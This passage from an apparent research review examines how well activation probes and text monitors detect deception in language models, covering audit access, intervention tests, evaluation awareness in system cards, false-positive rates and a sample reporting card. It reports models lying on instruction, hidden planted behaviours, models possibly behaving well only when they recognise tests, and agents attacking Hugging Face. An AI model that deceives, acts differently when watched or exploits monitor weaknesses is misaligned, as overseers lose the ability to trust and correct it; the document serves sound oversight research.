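On the largest model, there was no clear difference between the probe and the monitors. On Qwen3-8B, the probe and the reasoning-only monitor agreed on 93.6% of replies, even though the monitor caught no real cases (its F1 was zero). Two detectors that rarely fire will agree on most replies, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either one works.

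Probes have a clearer advantage in *Telling FIBS*, but its text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt. If the probe detected traces of a secret instruction in that prompt, part of its advantage came from information the monitors lacked. Gao asks researchers to state any such omission as part of the claim. Some of the commercial models used as monitors also did worse than open ones because their providers blocked requests.

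Text-only tools with supporting software worked best overall in *AuditBench* (2026), where AI agents investigate 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Tools that read a model's internals helped on some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers had to add several stages of filtering.

The ranking of audit methods may depend on how openly the test models state their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Text-only audits did better on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79), and a probe is least necessary for those models.

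### What an outside auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of labelled examples, and the size of the auditor's probe. Which of these mattered depended on the audit. More labelled examples and larger probes helped much more than access did in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access mattered most for checking whether a developer had reported the model's real response or one computed from another input. With only the reported prediction, AUROC stayed near 0.5 however much data the auditor had.

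For instructed lies, access to one layer was worth more than thirty times as many labelled replies:

| Labelled replies | Activations | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | none | 0.90 |
| 100 | one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | one layer | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, so an access rule based on one model might not suit another.

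These gains probably overstate how much access to activations would help a skilled auditor. The text version of the probe received a compressed count of the words, so it could learn much less from the text than a language model could. None of the probes received the system prompt, but when the model was instructed to lie, that prompt contained the instruction, and the activations can carry traces of it.

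These probes also transfer poorly to other kinds of lie, which further weakens the case for access. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the transfer score by only about 0.03. To check a general claim about lying, an auditor probably needs labelled examples of several kinds of lie more than they need additional layers.

Real investigations can be far more restricted than these experiments. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Under those terms, auditors could not run new honest prompts through the model to measure a probe's false positive rate.

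### Reading a feature and using it

A probe can detect a property that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may ignore information that a probe finds in an earlier one. Showing that the model uses the property therefore requires intervening on the activations, as Zou and colleagues called for. The intervention should affect behaviour more than a random change of similar size does.

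Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and separately by how strongly the model's choice responded to small changes in them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

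They then removed a set $S$ of features from the activation $h$:

$$\tilde h = h-\sum_{i\in S} f_i d_i$$

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The 6% probably also comes from removing 16 features, so it is fairer to compare it with the 13% than with the 27%. Ranking the features on half the statements and testing them on the other half gave 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% for the shared, probe-only and random features, respectively.

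Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. Removing the shared features changed more answers than removing the probe-only features, but it shifted the probe's reading by only 5%, compared with 24% for the probe-only features. A feature's effect on a probe is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

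Intervening on a feature can show that it affects behaviour without showing what it represents. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy did not improve, so the intervention had not made it honest. The test shows that the features influence the model's answers, but not that they represent a decision to deceive.

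How researchers train the probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied linear probes that predict a quantity. Without regularisation, the probes predicted it well but failed intervention tests, even on a toy model with exhaustive data. Probes whose regularisation was chosen using intervention results largely passed.

A probe needs an intervention test if it is used to explain why a model behaved as it did. A misuse alarm doesn't need this test, because a feature that reliably accompanies harmful requests is useful even if it doesn't affect the model's behavior.

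### Internal readings in system cards

Developers already publish statements about internal states in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. It also says that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

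Evaluations and real conversations contain different text, so their activations will differ whether or not the model treats the evaluations as tests. A probe could separate them by format or subject. Before taking the probe's success as evidence that the model is aware of being tested, one would want to know how well a text classifier separates the same prompts, and whether the probe still works when tests and real requests have similar wording.

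Researchers can test whether a representation affects a model's behaviour by intervening on it. Anthropic's system card of February 2026 has a chapter on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness, with sections on automated behavioural audits, deception and sycophancy, and biology knowledge. If a model behaves worse once researchers suppress the representation, its good behaviour in the original tests may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. A knowledge test can help show whether the intervention just damaged the model, but researchers would also need to compare the results with those from random changes of the same size.

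An earlier card from Anthropic has a section headed "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception". Such conflation would cause false alarms on fiction, so any reading labelled "deception" should be reported with the probe's false positive rate on role-play.

### When an imperfect probe informs and when it misleads

Smith and colleagues have doubts about labels, but they think a deception detector with any signal could reduce risk during evaluations, training and deployment. *Telling FIBS* goes further and recommends probes for every deployment of a potentially risky model, because they require few resources and do not depend on the model writing down its reasoning.

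If a probe has a true positive rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is a real case by 43. When one conversation in 1,000 is a real case, a reviewer who reads 100 flagged conversations will find about four real cases, while a reviewer who picks conversations at random would have to read about 1,000 to find one. The other 96 flagged conversations are false alarms, which take up the reviewer's time but do no other harm.

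One objection to accepting "any signal at all" is that a signal can point the wrong way, as the baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues did on one set of lies. A developer with labelled examples could reverse or discard such a probe, but a user who sees a high "deception" score beside an honest reply has no such examples. The argument for accepting any signal therefore depends on labelled cases, which Smith and colleagues say researchers lack for strategic deception.

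Plain-English readings of activations can mislead too. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in English and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Denamganaï tested a released system of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the reconstructing model to score descriptions. The original descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but higher than versions with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60% of the time (interval 47% to 73%).

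So a description can match the right conversation and still contain a false detail that barely affects the judge's assessment. The experiment assumed that the original descriptions were true and used no human readers, so it doesn't measure how often users would be misled. But it shows that matching a description to its activation is too easy a test for a display that people will read claim by claim.

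Feeding a probe's reading back to the model carries a similar risk, because a model wrongly told that its last answer was deceptive might withdraw a true statement. The two positions conflict mainly over uses like these, where nobody checks the reading before it has an effect. An imperfect probe is easy to defend when reviewers use its alarms only to choose what to read next.

### Evidence matched to use

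The table lists evidence for five uses. The second column gives requirements stated by a named source, and the third gives inferences from the evidence. Matching Gao's requirements to particular uses is also an inference.

| Use | Stated by a source | Inferred | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Gao: held-out ranking by a frozen probe | a reading of the highest-scoring cases; a check for wording shortcuts | a high score on data like the training set |
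| Aggregate trend | Shire and Kim: a recheck of the threshold after each model update | labelled samples of alarms from each period; an interval narrower than the reported change | a change in the flag rate |
| Reading shown to a user or fed back to the model | Gao: a stated target and a gain over a capable text monitor. Denamganaï: for readings in words, a test against equally specific false accounts | error rates on deployment-like cases; precision at a plausible base rate; a test of how people or the model react to wrong readings | AUROC; an intervention that changes behaviour |
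| Verdict on one reply | Smith and colleagues: confidently labelled examples of the deception in question | error rates at a locked threshold; the FPR on honest replies with similar wording; evidence besides the score | detection of instructed lies; a low average FPR |
| Automatic block | Gao: all the evidence for alarm-policy validity | a reviewed sample of live blocks; an FPR with an interval for each large group of users; a recheck before an updated model goes live | a low flag rate on live traffic |

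A probe result used as a research lead needs the least validation because the next experiment can refute it. Even a probe with reversed scores can be a useful lead if it prompts someone to investigate what the probe has learned.

Aggregate trends can mislead, as verdicts on single replies can, because averaging does not remove a change in the false positive rate. If flags rise from 0.50% to 0.60% of replies, the cause may be more deception, a new model version or users who write more fiction. Labelling a random sample of alarms from before and after the rise would help distinguish these explanations.

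To judge whether a single reply is deceptive, a developer needs the probe's false positive rate on that type of reply. A probe may have a rate of 1% overall but 20% on honest refusals, so the 20% applies if the reply is a refusal. The developer also needs verified cases of the same kind of deception. No such cases exist yet for strategic deception, so a probe score alone cannot justify the verdict "the model is deceiving you".

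Using a probe to block automatically requires evidence about its FPR in each group as well as on average. Gao notes that a developer may need to hold the FPR below the limit in the worst-affected group, which takes far more data. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299 honest cases for a single group. Certifying that limit for 20 groups, with 95% confidence that it holds for all of them, takes at least 597 cases per group, or 11,940 in total, if the developer divides the allowed 5% risk of failure equally among the groups.

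### A reporting card

Gao ties every claim about a monitor to eight fields: target, observability, identity, timing, unit, comparator, calibration and cost. The card below fills them in for a hypothetical probe and adds inferred rows for results and limits. The probe looks for replies in which an assistant denies knowledge it has, and its scores go to human reviewers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
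| Target | the reply denies knowledge that the model shows when someone asks neutrally |
| Observability | the text monitor sees the system prompt, conversation and reply |
| Identity | no question appears in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets |
| Timing | after the reply is complete |
| Unit | one conversation, scored by its highest-scoring reply |
| Comparator | a language model that reads the same text, with the same FPR limit |
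| Calibration | 1,000 honest conversations from March; threshold at the fifth-highest score, for a 1% limit with 95% confidence |
| Cost | about 100 false alarms a day in 20,000 conversations; 3 minutes of review each |
| FPR in April | 10 of 2,000 honest conversations, 0.5% (0.2% to 0.9%) |
| TPR in April | 84 of 140 verified cases, 60% (51% to 68%) |
| Gain over comparator | 10 percentage points in TPR (2 to 18) |
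| Worst group | medical questions: 7 false alarms in 100 honest conversations, 7% (3% to 14%) |
| Expected precision | 11% if one conversation in 1,000 is a real case; 1.2% if one in 10,000 is |
| Intervention test | none |
| Valid for | the tested model version only; recheck after any update |
| Permitted use | choosing which conversations reviewers read first |

The results support a claim that the activations add information beyond the text, and spending five hours a day reviewing false alarms may be acceptable. They do not support showing the score to users as a sign that the model is hiding something, because most high scores would be false alarms at either base rate. Without an intervention test, the card also cannot include the claim that the model relies on the feature when it denies knowledge.

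The false alarm rate on medical questions would rule out an automatic block. These questions make up 5% of the honest test conversations but produce 7 of the 10 false alarms, so their false alarm rate is 7%, compared with 0.5% overall. The developer also could not certify a separate 1% threshold for them. If medical questions also make up 5% of the calibration set, it contains only about 50 medical conversations, far fewer than the 299 needed.
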